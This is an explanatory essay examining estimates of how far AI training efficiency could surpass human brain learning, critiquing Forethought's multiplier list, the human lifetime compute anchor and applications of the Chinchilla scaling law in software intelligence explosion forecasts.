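# How far AI could exceed the learning efficiency of the human brain: the multipliers in software intelligence explosion estimates

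## What is being compared when AI learning is measured against the brain

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve their own software, while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including the learning algorithms, the training data, and the techniques developers apply to a model after its main training. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the research that improves software. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Even if it speeds up, it must eventually stop, because software can get only so much performance out of fixed hardware. A forecast of such an explosion therefore needs an estimate of how much better software can get.

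The dependence is explicit in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper's model has a parameter r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r stays above 1, progress accelerates without end. To prevent that, the model lowers r by a fixed amount each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the "effective limits", the point beyond which software cannot become more efficient in practice. Forethought's median starting value for r is 1.2, so r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the start and the limits. If the limits were twice as many doublings away, progress would accelerate for twice as many doublings.

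Forethought estimates that the limits of learning efficiency lie 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) beyond ASARA, its name for AI that can fully automate AI research. It gets this range by adding two estimates, one of how far ASARA's training falls short of human learning and one of how far human learning falls short of the limits. The first is based on a comparison between two amounts of computation, and the second on a list of separate multipliers.

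### Measures of a good learner

Training efficiency is how much capability a learner gains per FLOP it uses for learning. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and developers measure training runs in FLOPs. In these counts, 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Sample efficiency is how much capability a learner gains per unit of data or experience, regardless of how much computation it uses on each unit.

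A learner can be efficient with compute but very inefficient with experience. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates that it took about 1e23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. That is roughly a tenth of her estimate for the computation a human brain performs while growing up and training for a career. But AlphaStar needed about 10,000 human lifetimes of experience, while a human professional needs some years of practice. AlphaStar could get through so much experience with so little compute because its network was tiny. It used about 1e10 FLOP per second of experience, a hundred-thousandth of the usual estimate for the brain. The comparison is loose, since AlphaStar learned one game and a person learns a great many things. Still, it shows that we can't tell who learns more per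 FLOP just from the fact that humans learn from far fewer examples.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better software, measured against a fixed baseline. If a new algorithm matches an old model's performance with a third of the computation, then 1e25 FLOP spent with the new algorithm count as 3e25. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that physical computation in frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010, and that better algorithms contribute a further factor of about 3 a year, for a combined factor of more than 10. Forethought rounds this to 10, and so treats 6 to 16 OOMs as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

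Epoch AI (2025) uses effective compute in *GATE*, its model of AI's economic effects, but acknowledges that the concept reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses how an improvement may help more at one scale of computation than at another. The model also leaves out the availability and quality of data. Both omissions matter for a comparison with the brain, because better data is one of the gains Forethought hopes for and the comparison spans many scales.

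### The human lifetime anchor

The measure of human learning is the brain's rate of computation multiplied by the time a person spends growing up and learning a profession.

The rate comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software, to perform the tasks a brain performs. Carlsmith talked to more than 30 experts and considered four methods, giving the most weight to the one based on the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other. An average synapse receives an electrical pulse, or spike, between once every ten seconds and once a second. (Energy limits the rate. On one estimate he cites, 1.8 spikes per second per neuron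 would use more than the brain's normal energy supply.) That makes 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second. In the simplest model, each one raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. Allowing for learning and for more complicated processes inside neurons, Carlsmith finds a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second plausible.

Carlsmith judges that 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, with less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 1e21. He also says that people should treat these numbers as tentative, with good reason. One team he discusses needed a seven-layer artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of a single detailed model of a cortical neuron. Running such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2e21 FLOP per second, two million times the central figure. Carlsmith doesn't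 treat this as strong evidence, partly because a smaller network might do the job. But there is little evidence from neuroscience to settle the question. Researchers have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of contexts.

The 1e15 figure is an estimate of how much computation would be enough to match the brain, so it is not the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows a builder how many bricks are enough but not the minimum needed.

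Cotra counts about a billion seconds, or 32 years, from infancy to peak productivity. Multiplying this by 1e15 FLOP per second for the brain gives 1e24 FLOP, the human lifetime anchor.

The figure covers everything the brain does in those years. A billion seconds is clock time, so it includes sleep, meals and schooling that has no bearing on the eventual job. The figure also combines learning and acting, because a brain does both at once, whereas AI developers count the compute for training a model separately from the compute for running it. It leaves out memory and data movement, which Carlsmith assumes are adequate even though they are often the bottleneck in computers. It also leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth.

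### What Cotra did with the anchor

Cotra wrote her report, also for Open Philanthropy, to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. As Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report, she treats the brain as a proof of concept. Some amount of computation "trained" the brain, so a similar amount might train a machine. People can reasonably disagree about the amount, so she works through six hypotheses, including the human lifetime.

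Even assuming that the lifetime was the right anchor, she raised her median estimate by 3 OOMs, to around 1e27 FLOP, for three reasons. AI systems of the day needed far more experience than people do (100 lifetimes of reading for the language model GPT-3, 200 lifetimes of play for OpenAI's Dota 2 system). Human-made artefacts tend to cost 3 to 5 OOMs more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She gave the whole hypothesis a weight of about 5%, partly because companies could already afford training runs in the lower part of its range, and none had produced anything transformative.

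Cotra doubted that the algorithms of 2020 could match human learning, whereas Forethought asks how far algorithms could go if they kept improving. The anchor could therefore be a poor forecast and still be a good yardstick. Her doubts are still relevant to timing, though. In 2020 she knew of no plausible path to a dramatic and quick improvement in how much data AI systems need, and the first few OOMs of Forethought's headroom consist of catching up with the brain, which already needs far less.

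### From ASARA to the brain

Forethought estimates the first gap with a calculation it calls "very toy". If training ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP and a human lifetime takes 1e24, ASARA's training is 4 OOMs less efficient than a person's. Forethought widens this to 2 to 6 OOMs to allow for uncertainty about both numbers.

The division only makes sense if the two training processes produce comparable workers, so Forethought assumes that a FLOP of a trained ASARA's thinking is, on average, as useful for AI research as a FLOP of a human expert's. Forethought chose this assumption because it fits its definition of ASARA, in which 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each human researcher. A company that can run 1e21 FLOP per second, at 1e15 FLOP per second per human-equivalent, gets a million human-equivalents. Spread over 1,000 human researchers, that is 1,000 for each,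 close to the 900 (30 × 30) in the definition. This shows that the assumption is consistent with the definition, but it isn't independent evidence that AI will think as efficiently as people do when it automates research.

The estimated gap of 4 OOMs depends on the assumed rate of brain computation and the size of the training run, so the table gives the gap for different values of each. A negative number means that ASARA's training would already be more efficient than a person's.

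| Brain, FLOP per second | Human lifetime, FLOP | Gap if ASARA takes 1e27 | Gap if ASARA takes 1e28 | Gap if ASARA takes 1e29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1e21 | 1e30 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, spans four orders of magnitude, which is as wide as Forethought's entire range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. Forethought's range should probably be wider at both ends, because there is also uncertainty about the training run.

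Forethought still takes its brain figure of 1e15 FLOP/s from Carlsmith's 2020 report, but the training run it compares with the brain has changed. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough Forethought research note from six months before the main estimate, assumed a future GPT-6 trained with 1e29 FLOP and so found a gap of 5 OOMs. The main estimate's gap is smaller only because it assumed a smaller run, of 1e28 FLOP. The largest run of 2019, AlphaStar, used 1e23 FLOP, and growth of 4.5 times a year from there would give about 4e27 in 2026 and pass 1e28 in 2027. This extrapolation puts Forethought's figure close to the frontier. Each further year at that pace before ASARA arrives would add about two thirds of an OOM to the gap.

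The gap may also overstate the brain's lead, because part of a 1e28 FLOP training run goes to learning law, chemistry and several dozen languages, which no human AI researcher learns. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that language models already had more general knowledge than any living person by early 2023. A fair comparison would count only the compute used to teach ASARA what the researcher knows, but nobody has a good way of separating that from the rest.

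### The scaling law

Arguments about how far learning could improve lean on a formula for how the error of a language model depends on its size and its data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted it to several hundred training runs at DeepMind. It goes by the name of Chinchilla, after the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

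L is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little data. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data and found a better fit with E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, so the decimals are not very reliable.

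Training a model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making the prediction takes two FLOP per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

By these two rules, a learner is undertrained if a smaller one trained on more data would do better with about the same computation. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, for about 5.0e23 FLOP. On the original constants, its size penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty 0.25. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the data, for about 5.9e23 FLOP, with penalties of 0.08 and 0.16. Its total penalty is lower, for slightly more computation. Forethought uses the rule of thumb from this work, about 20 tokens per parameter, and argues that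 the brain is badly undertrained by this standard.

The formula also implies that if a developer always splits a budget of C FLOP optimally between N and D, the error above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), which is C^(−0.15) with the original constants. Ten times the computation (one OOM) therefore removes about 30% of that error, and 4 OOMs cut it to about a quarter. The formula doesn't measure how much more capable this makes a system at research.

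### Upward and downward gains

If new software makes training ten times as efficient, developers can train a more capable model with the same computation, which is an upward gain, or reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, which is a downward gain. The two are symmetric in the formula, but in practice downward gains reach a limit much sooner. Forethought gives the example that nobody could train human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses for a single forward pass, which produces one token. Forethought therefore treats its multipliers beyond the brain as upward gains and thinks the downward limits could be much smaller.

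This complicates the total of 6 to 16 OOMs. The gap between ASARA and the brain is a downward comparison, in which similar capability takes 1e24 FLOP instead of 1e28, while the multipliers beyond the brain are upward comparisons. Adding them assumes that a learning method that needs 10,000 times less compute at the scale of one human life would still provide a 10,000-fold gain when it has 1e28 FLOP to use. *GATE*'s caveat about improvements that vary with scale applies fully here, because nobody has observed a brain-like learner with 10,000 lifetimes' worth of computation.

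## The published lists of multipliers and where their numbers came from

Forethought estimates how far human learning is from the effective limits by listing seven ways to improve on a human learner and giving each a multiplier. Three improve the data the brain learns from, and four improve its learning algorithm.

| Proposed gain over human learning | Multiplier | In OOMs | Basis for the number |
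|---|---|---|---|
| Enough data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | Chinchilla scaling law, applied to the brain |
| A larger share of relevant data | at least 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Hours of focused learning per day |
| Data of higher quality | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Guess |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | Guess |
| Going beyond the variation between humans | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Conversion of computation into IQ points |
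| Fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Guess |
| Better coordination between learners | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Guess |
| **Product of all seven** | 7,290 to 9e13 | 4 to 14 | |
| **After the cut for double counting** | | 4 to 10 | |
| **With the gap from ASARA to the brain (2 to 6)** | | 6 to 16 | |

14 OOMs looked extremely high to Forethought, which also suspected that some gains appeared under more than one heading, so it lowered the top of the range to 10 OOMs and left the bottom at 4. Without that cut, the final total would run from 6 to 20 OOMs.

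The two products are 10 orders of magnitude apart. The brain's shortage of data accounts for 4 of these, and data quality for another 2.

Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, assumes that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel, and treating each range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale would give a combined range of roughly 6.5 to 11.5 OOMs before any cut. The low end of that range is much higher than Forethought's. Forethought's wider range is easier to defend if the errors are related, which seems likely when one team collected all the guesses. Its simulation then treats every total between 6 and 16 OOMs as equally likely and gives no weight to totals outside that range.

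### Which numbers have a calculation behind them

Tom Davidson, one of the paper's two authors, described the method in the online discussion after its publication. He interviewed various people about how learning could become more efficient than the brain's, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. For three of the seven items, though, a reader can redo at least part of the calculation.

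The largest multiplier comes from the claim that the brain has too little data for its size. Forethought counts the brain's roughly 1e14 synapses as parameters and assumes one data point per second for 30 years, or about 1e9 data points. By the rule of thumb of 20 data points per parameter, a network of that size should get 2e15, about two million times as many. A smaller network that learned for longer could then match the brain's performance with much less computation. The estimated saving was over 5 OOMs based on a rough diagram, and 4.5 when Tamay Besiroglu, who also refitted the Chinchilla formula, wrote code to calculate it. The multiplier's range is 10 to 100,000. The top is close to Besiroglu's result, and the bottom allows for the possibility that the brain's best balance of size and data is nothing like a language model's.

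For the share of relevant data, Forethought gets a factor of 3 by reasoning that a human machine learning expert spends at most 8 hours a day on focused, relevant learning, while an AI system could spend all 24. The human lifetime anchor counts the brain's computation over all 24 hours, so the comparison is at least consistent. A factor of 10 would correspond to 2.4 hours a day, or about 26,000 hours by the age of 30. Forethought says "at least" because plausible figures for the time spent on relevant material are lower still if poetry and history lessons are excluded.

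The item on variation between humans assumes that combining all the best mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise human intelligence by over 100 IQ points. To turn this into a multiplier, Forethought treats a doubling of the computation in a human lifetime of learning as equivalent to about 30 IQ points. A hundred points is then 3.3 doublings, or a factor of 10. The low end of the range, a factor of 3, corresponds to about 48 points. The conversion depends entirely on the 30-point figure, which is another back-of-the-envelope estimate.

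Forethought gives reasons for the other four gains but no calculation of their size:

- **Data quality.** People learn much faster from material that an outstanding communicator has taken trouble over. AI could prepare better material still, including demonstrations of superhuman performance.
- **Physical constraints.** Signals in the brain travel slowly over real distances. The brain also can't use one set of connection strengths in many places at once, as AI networks do, and each synapse adjusts itself using only information from nearby. On the other side of the ledger, computer chips have constraints of their own, such as access to memory, and evolution had the advantage of developing the brain's hardware and its learning algorithm together.
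- **Fundamental improvements.** Evolution searches blindly and can get stuck with poor designs. The human genome holds about 1e9 bits, which limits how complicated the brain's learning algorithm can be, and AI could write much longer ones.
- **Coordination.** People have to put their thoughts into words, while copies of an AI system could exchange their internal states directly. This would raise what a large team can achieve, so the item measures something different from the rest of the list, which is about how well a single learner learns.

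Davidson described the range for fundamental improvements as "especially ungrounded". The category is in effect a catch-all for improvements not listed elsewhere, which he added after a reviewer pointed out that there could be some. Leaving it out would have biased the estimate downwards, but it is hard to see how anyone could put a number on unspecified improvements.

At their high ends, the three items with a calculation multiply to 1e7, or 7 OOMs, and the four without one multiply to 9e6, also about 7 OOMs. So half of the 14 OOMs comes from guesses, and 5 of the remaining 7 come from applying a formula for language models to the brain. Counting only the items with a calculation, the gain beyond human learning would be 2 to 7 OOMs.

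### How the totals changed

Davidson and colleagues had already listed the same seven sources of gain in a research note in February 2025, before the August 2025 paper. They gave no separate figures but said that together the sources add 4 to 12 OOMs, citing Davidson's own forthcoming work for the range. Adding the note's gap of 5 OOMs between a future GPT-6 and the brain gave a total of 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of about 13. They made no deduction for double counting, and suggested that gains other than training efficiency would probably push the figure somewhat higher.

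When Forethought published the full list in August, it still gave the product of the multipliers as 4 to 12 OOMs, but it lowered the top to 10 because of the risk of double counting. This moved the midpoint of the gains beyond the brain from 8 OOMs to 7. Forethought also replaced the fixed gap of 5 OOMs with a range of 2 to 6, whose midpoint is 4. Together, these changes lowered the midpoint of the overall total from 13 OOMs to 11.

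The researcher Lukas Finnveden then added the high ends in OOMs and got 5 + 1 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 14, not 12. He also noted that the words "at least" in the item on relevant data might justify a higher total. Davidson agreed, corrected the product to 14 OOMs, and left the final figure at 10. This increased the deduction for double counting from 2 OOMs to 4 without any new argument about how much the items overlap. When Davidson reran the simulation with an upper limit of 16 OOMs instead of 10, the chance of more than three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of more than ten years rose from about 15% to about 25%.

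Finnveden also doubted that 14 OOMs was so extreme for the limits of any technology, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, so much of their progress was catching up.

Forethought cites, as a reason for scepticism about a high ceiling, that the largest well-documented gain in training efficiency is about 2 OOMs in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Finnveden pointed out that this is a downward gain, the same performance for less computation, while Forethought's limits are on upward gains. Davidson accepted that this weakens the case against a high ceiling, and said he knew of no data on upward gains.

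### The objection that nothing caps the ranges

Another reader asked why the ranges stop where they do. If better data could make learning 300 times as efficient, why not 3,000 or 3 million times? The known laws of physics hardly constrain the answer, and the reader found no argument in the paper that the larger numbers were less likely. The reader also worried that a 40-page paper with a simulation would make people think the forecast had much more evidence behind it than it did.

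Nobody has a physical law that limits how much a learner can get out of a FLOP, as there is for the energy efficiency of computer chips. In the February note, Davidson and colleagues estimate how much more efficient chips could become by starting from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The limit allows about 3e20 erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per FLOP, that makes 3e19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 OOMs better than the 1e13 of chips at the time. The figure of ten erasures is debatable, and reversible computing might get around the limit, but the ceiling follows from a law of physics. For learning, Forethought can say that no software will ever get expert performance out of a basic calculator, which is surely true but leaves a wide range of possible limits.

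Davidson conceded much of this. He agreed that the uncertainty about the limits is wider than the simulation assumes, and that a wider range would put more weight on very dramatic outcomes. But he denied that the paper contains no evidence about the size of the explosion, and gave five kinds:

1. The parameter r, which measures the returns to software research, may already be below 1 when ASARA arrives. Progress would then slow down from the start, wherever the limits are.
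2. Ten OOMs is a lot by historical standards. It exceeds all the efficiency gains ever made in many areas of technology, so r could well fall below 1 along the way.
3. The gap between ASARA and human learning has an estimate of its own, and a much larger or smaller gap would have changed the forecast.
4. Some of the gains beyond the brain have fairly transparent estimates. He named the shortage of data, the share of relevant data and the variation between humans.
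5. The remaining gains have only the guesses of people with relevant expertise. He called these numbers "particularly untrustworthy", but the interviews might have turned up no large improvements at all, and instead they turned up several.

This defends the forecast reasonably well but only partly answers the objection. The returns to research and the historical record bear on whether progress would reach the limits, and the gap between ASARA and the brain lies below human level. Only the last two points are about how far the limits lie beyond the brain. Expert guesses are some evidence that a gain exists, which supports the low ends of the ranges, but much weaker evidence that the gain stops at 30 or 300. Davidson more or less grants this when he says that, for some factors, the paper has no explicit argument against an enormous gain.

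After the exchange, Forethought added warnings to the paper that the limits involve a fair amount of guesswork, and that fundamental improvements and freedom from physical constraints could plausibly exceed the top of their ranges. The published 10 OOMs is therefore the top of a best guess, not an upper bound.

### A ceiling without a list

Epoch AI chose a much lower number for a similar limit in *GATE*, without listing separate gains. The model caps software efficiency at 1e5 times (5 OOMs) its level at the start of 2025, though users can set the cap anywhere from 50 to 1e8 times. Epoch AI calls the figure highly speculative and gives three rough arguments for it.

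In one argument, *GATE* estimates the least computation that could train an image classifier. It uses a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke that a network needs at least n × d parameters to fit n examples smoothly when the data vary in d independent ways. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, *GATE* sets n to 1,000 and d to 40, which gives 40,000 parameters. It allows 400 tokens per picture, or 400,000 in all. Training would take about 1e11 FLOP by the 6ND rule. A leading classifier, ViT-Huge/14, took 4e21 FLOP, so the room for improvement is around 10 OOMs.

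That figure is probably much too high. Setting n to the number of classes amounts to learning each class from a single picture, but ImageNet has about 1.3 million training pictures. Using that number in the formula reduces the room for improvement to a little over 4 OOMs. The theorem also gives only a minimum network size, and a network that small might not be able to learn the task at all.

The next argument compares AI with the human lifetime anchor, as Forethought does, but gets 12 OOMs where Forethought gets 4, because the two use different figures for training compute. *GATE* takes its figure of 1e36 FLOP for human-level AI from an earlier model of Davidson's, while Forethought assumes 1e28 FLOP for ASARA.

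Finally, Epoch AI extrapolates from past progress. Algorithms for language and vision have improved by about 0.4 OOMs a year, or about 4 OOMs since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks another 4 OOMs are more likely than not. This is a forecast of probable progress, so the limit could be much higher. The default of 5 OOMs is still closest to this estimate, and the estimates from the other two arguments, 10 and 12 OOMs, fall outside the range that *GATE* offers its users.

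The two ceilings are further apart than they look, because *GATE* counts from the software of early 2025 and Forethought counts from ASARA. In a variant of its model that starts from present-day AI, Forethought adds 3 OOMs for the progress made before ASARA, which makes its range 9 to 19 OOMs. Even the bottom of that range is above the highest value in *GATE*. Part of the gap exists because *GATE* leaves out data, which accounts for 2 to 8.5 OOMs of Forethought's list. But without the three data items, Forethought's range would still start at about 7 OOMs, 2 more than Epoch AI's default.

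## Training longer than a human lifetime and using larger models

The largest multiplier on Forethought's list, 10 to 100,000 for the brain's shortage of data, is based on the Chinchilla scaling law. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is not believable, so the question is which of the premises to reject.

### The calculation

For the brain, N is 1e14 synapses and D is 1e9 data points. With DeepMind's published constants, the penalty for limited size, A/N^a, is 406.4/(1e14)^0.34, or 0.007. The penalty for limited data, B/D^b, is 410.7/(1e9)^0.28, or 1.240. They sum to 1.247, and nearly all of this avoidable error comes from a lack of data. By the 6ND rule, training such a network takes 6e23 FLOP, close to the human lifetime anchor of 1e24.

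The next step is to find the network that reaches the same avoidable error with the least training computation, which is proportional to N times D. At that minimum, a 1% increase in N lowers the error by as much as a 1% increase in D, since otherwise shifting computation from one to the other would help. This happens when a times the size penalty equals b times the data penalty. The two penalties must add up to 1.247, so the size penalty is 0.563 and the data penalty is 0.684. Solving for N and D gives 2.5e8 parameters and 8.4e9 data points, so training takes 1.3e19 FLOP. This is about 47,000 times less than the brain's 6e23 FLOP, a reduction of 4.7 OOMs.

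Besiroglu and colleagues found that DeepMind's constants fit its own training runs poorly because the paper rounded them too heavily and the program that fitted them stopped too early. The table repeats the calculation with the unrounded constants and with the corrected ones.

| Constants | Brain's avoidable error | Parameters of the cheapest equal network | Its data points | Its training FLOP | Saving in OOMs |
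|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, rounded | 1.25 | 2.5e8 | 8.4e9 | 1.3e19 | 4.7 |
| DeepMind's, unrounded | 1.13 | 3.5e8 | 8.3e9 | 1.7e19 | 4.5 |
| Corrected | 1.07 | 2.9e8 | 7.0e9 | 1.2e19 | 4.7 |

The unrounded constants reproduce the 4.5 OOMs that Forethought reports. The choice of constants has little effect on this result, though it greatly affects how well the law fits DeepMind's own runs.

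### A small language model as good as a brain

A network with 2.5e8 parameters is a sixth the size of the largest version of GPT-2. A single AI chip that sustains 4e14 FLOP per second could train it in about nine hours. Developers have trained many networks of this size on this much text, and none of them can do what an educated 30-year-old can. If the law described brains, these networks would match that person. So the law can't describe brains as it stands, and the 4.7 OOMs can't be a measurement.

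Part of the problem is extrapolation. DeepMind's runs covered networks of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. The small network in the calculation falls inside that range, but the brain has 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest network and a fifth of the data of the shortest run, or 0.00001 data points per parameter. The law already fits poorly at much higher ratios of data to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because their errors were far higher than those of other models with similar computation.

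A better formula for text models doesn't help, though. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, confirm on newer training runs that the Chinchilla law errs most where size and data are badly out of balance. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power k, so that each penalty affects how much the other matters:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

On their two main sets of runs, k is between 0.31 and 0.45 (a value of 1 would recover the Chinchilla law), and the errors at the edges shrink considerably. Putting the brain's numbers into these fits makes the conclusion more absurd, raising the saving to about 5.5 OOMs and shrinking the network that equals a brain to around 50 to 110 million parameters.

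The more likely explanation is that people learn much more from each data point than transformers (the network design behind today's language models). Forethought allows that the brain may scale differently, but still finds it very plausible that the brain is undertrained, because no organism lives long enough to learn for thousands of years.

Part of the calculation still holds if the brain follows a scaling law with the same exponents but better constants. As long as a lack of data still causes most of the brain's avoidable error, the learner that matches the brain with the least computation needs seven or eight times as much experience as a person gets, whatever the constants are. The constants determine how small that learner can be. The saving in computation is the factor by which the network can shrink, divided by seven or eight.

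This gives a more intuitive way to judge the multiplier. For a saving of 10, a network with about a seventieth of the brain's synapses would have to match a human expert after seven lifetimes of experience. For a saving of 100,000, a network 700,000 times smaller than the brain would have to do the same. A seventieth of a human brain weighs about 20 grams, roughly as much as a small monkey's brain. The essayist Gwern Branwen collects some relevant evidence in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a proposal discussed below. People can lose half of their brain early in childhood and still develop surprisingly well, and brain volume has only a modest effect on intelligence. So a factor of 2 in size looks easy, but that is far from 70, and nobody has tested whether seven lifetimes of experience would make up for a smaller brain.

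### Synapses and seconds

Two of the premises are conventions for counting, and they matter to very different degrees.

Researchers disagree about how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to. Gwern notes that many results in neuroscience suggest thousands. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, has argued that much of the complexity in biological systems is irrelevant to their function, just as a transistor acts as a switch even though a physical model of one has 22 parameters. The dispute barely affects the estimate for the undertrained brain, because the size penalty is so small that the brain's performance in the formula depends almost entirely on its data. If the brain's compute stays at the lifetime anchor of 1e24 FLOP, the corrected constants give a saving of 4.9 to 5.0 OOMs for any number of parameters from 1e12 to 1e17.

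The count of data points, by contrast, matters a great deal. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that people hear and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, and that all their senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions. A 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong reaches a much higher figure by counting what the eyes send to the brain. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying about 10 bits per second. With an allowance for the overlap between the two eyes, the total by the age of 12 is 2.4e15 bits. At the post's rate of four bits per token of text, this equals 6e14 tokens, 15 times as many as in the largest open text collections.

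| What counts as a data point | Data points | Saving in OOMs, with the brain at 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read | 2e8 | 6.3 |
| One per second for 30 years | 1e9 | 4.9 |
| All sensory input, in tokens | 1e11 | 0.9 |
| Output of the eyes, at four bits each | 6e14 | −5.5 |

Each tenfold increase in the count lowers the saving by about 2 OOMs. In the bottom row there is no saving, because an optimally trained transformer would need 300,000 times the brain's computation to match it, and the brain would not be undertrained.

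There are good reasons to reject the bottom row. Gwern points out that raw sensory input is extremely repetitive, as when someone sits in a room looking at a computer screen, and that attempts to measure the information in a picture usually arrive at a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel and Byrnes both observe that people born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else. Vision makes up nearly all of the sensory data, so if that data were the main source of human ability, blindness should impair learning much more than it does. The same argument counts, less strongly, against 1e11. One data point per second is therefore a fair compromise, but no experiment shows that a person learns as much from a second of experience as a transformer learns from a token of text. The true figure could easily be 10 times higher or lower, which would move the estimate by 2 OOMs.

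### Spending the same computation on more experience

So far the gain has been downward (the same performance from less compute), whereas Forethought counts its multipliers upward (better performance from the same compute). With DeepMind's rounded constants, the best use of the brain's 6e23 FLOP is a network with 3.3e10 parameters that learns from 3e12 data points, or 3,000 human lifetimes of experience. The corrected constants give a network about twice as large and 1.4e12 data points, or 1,400 lifetimes. The avoidable error drops to between a fifth and a seventh of the brain's.

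This is the same gain of 4.7 OOMs as before, but here it depends on whether someone can supply the experience, and it is smaller with less experience. The next table uses the corrected constants, keeps computation at 6e23 FLOP, and shrinks the network as the data grow.

| Lifetimes of experience | Gain over one lifetime, in OOMs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 |

The first few lifetimes of training bring the largest gains. Three lifetimes are enough to reach 10, the low end of Forethought's range, so 10 looks like a fairly cautious lower bound if the brain follows anything like this law. Reaching the high end takes well over a thousand lifetimes.

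AI systems already learn from far more than that. The largest open text collections hold 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or 15,000 to 40,000 lifetimes at one data point per second. Developers also usually train on more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Today's language models therefore already have the full benefit of this gain. Nobody has yet built a learner that gets as much as a person does out of each data point and can also make use of thousands of lifetimes of data. The two abilities may not be compatible. The LessWrong post describes the brain as running a learning procedure tuned for a huge network with very little data, which might learn little from its thousandth lifetime of data.

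The extra experience also has to be new. A second lifetime of reading is useful to a researcher because there are many good books left, but by the thousandth lifetime the human work in any one field has run out, and AI would have to generate the rest of the experience itself. AI would need even more data at the scale Forethought considers, because Forethought's upward gains start from ASARA's 1e28 FLOP. Using that much compute optimally takes between 1.5e14 data points (with corrected constants) and 6e14 (with DeepMind's), which is 150,000 to 600,000 lifetimes and at least four times the size of the largest open text collections.

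### How much data a larger network saves

The trade also works in the other direction, with more parameters making up for less data. Starting from an optimally trained network, suppose the number of parameters grows without limit while the error stays the same. The size penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow to take up the whole of the avoidable error. Working this through, the amount of data needed falls by a factor of

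((a + b)/a)^(1/b)

which is 8.5 with DeepMind's constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. The factor depends only on the exponents, so it is the same for small networks and large ones. The exponents that Videau and colleagues fitted give about 3 to 9. In the formula the brain already has nearly all of this benefit. Compared with the small network that equals it, it has 390,000 times as many parameters and needs an eighth of the data.

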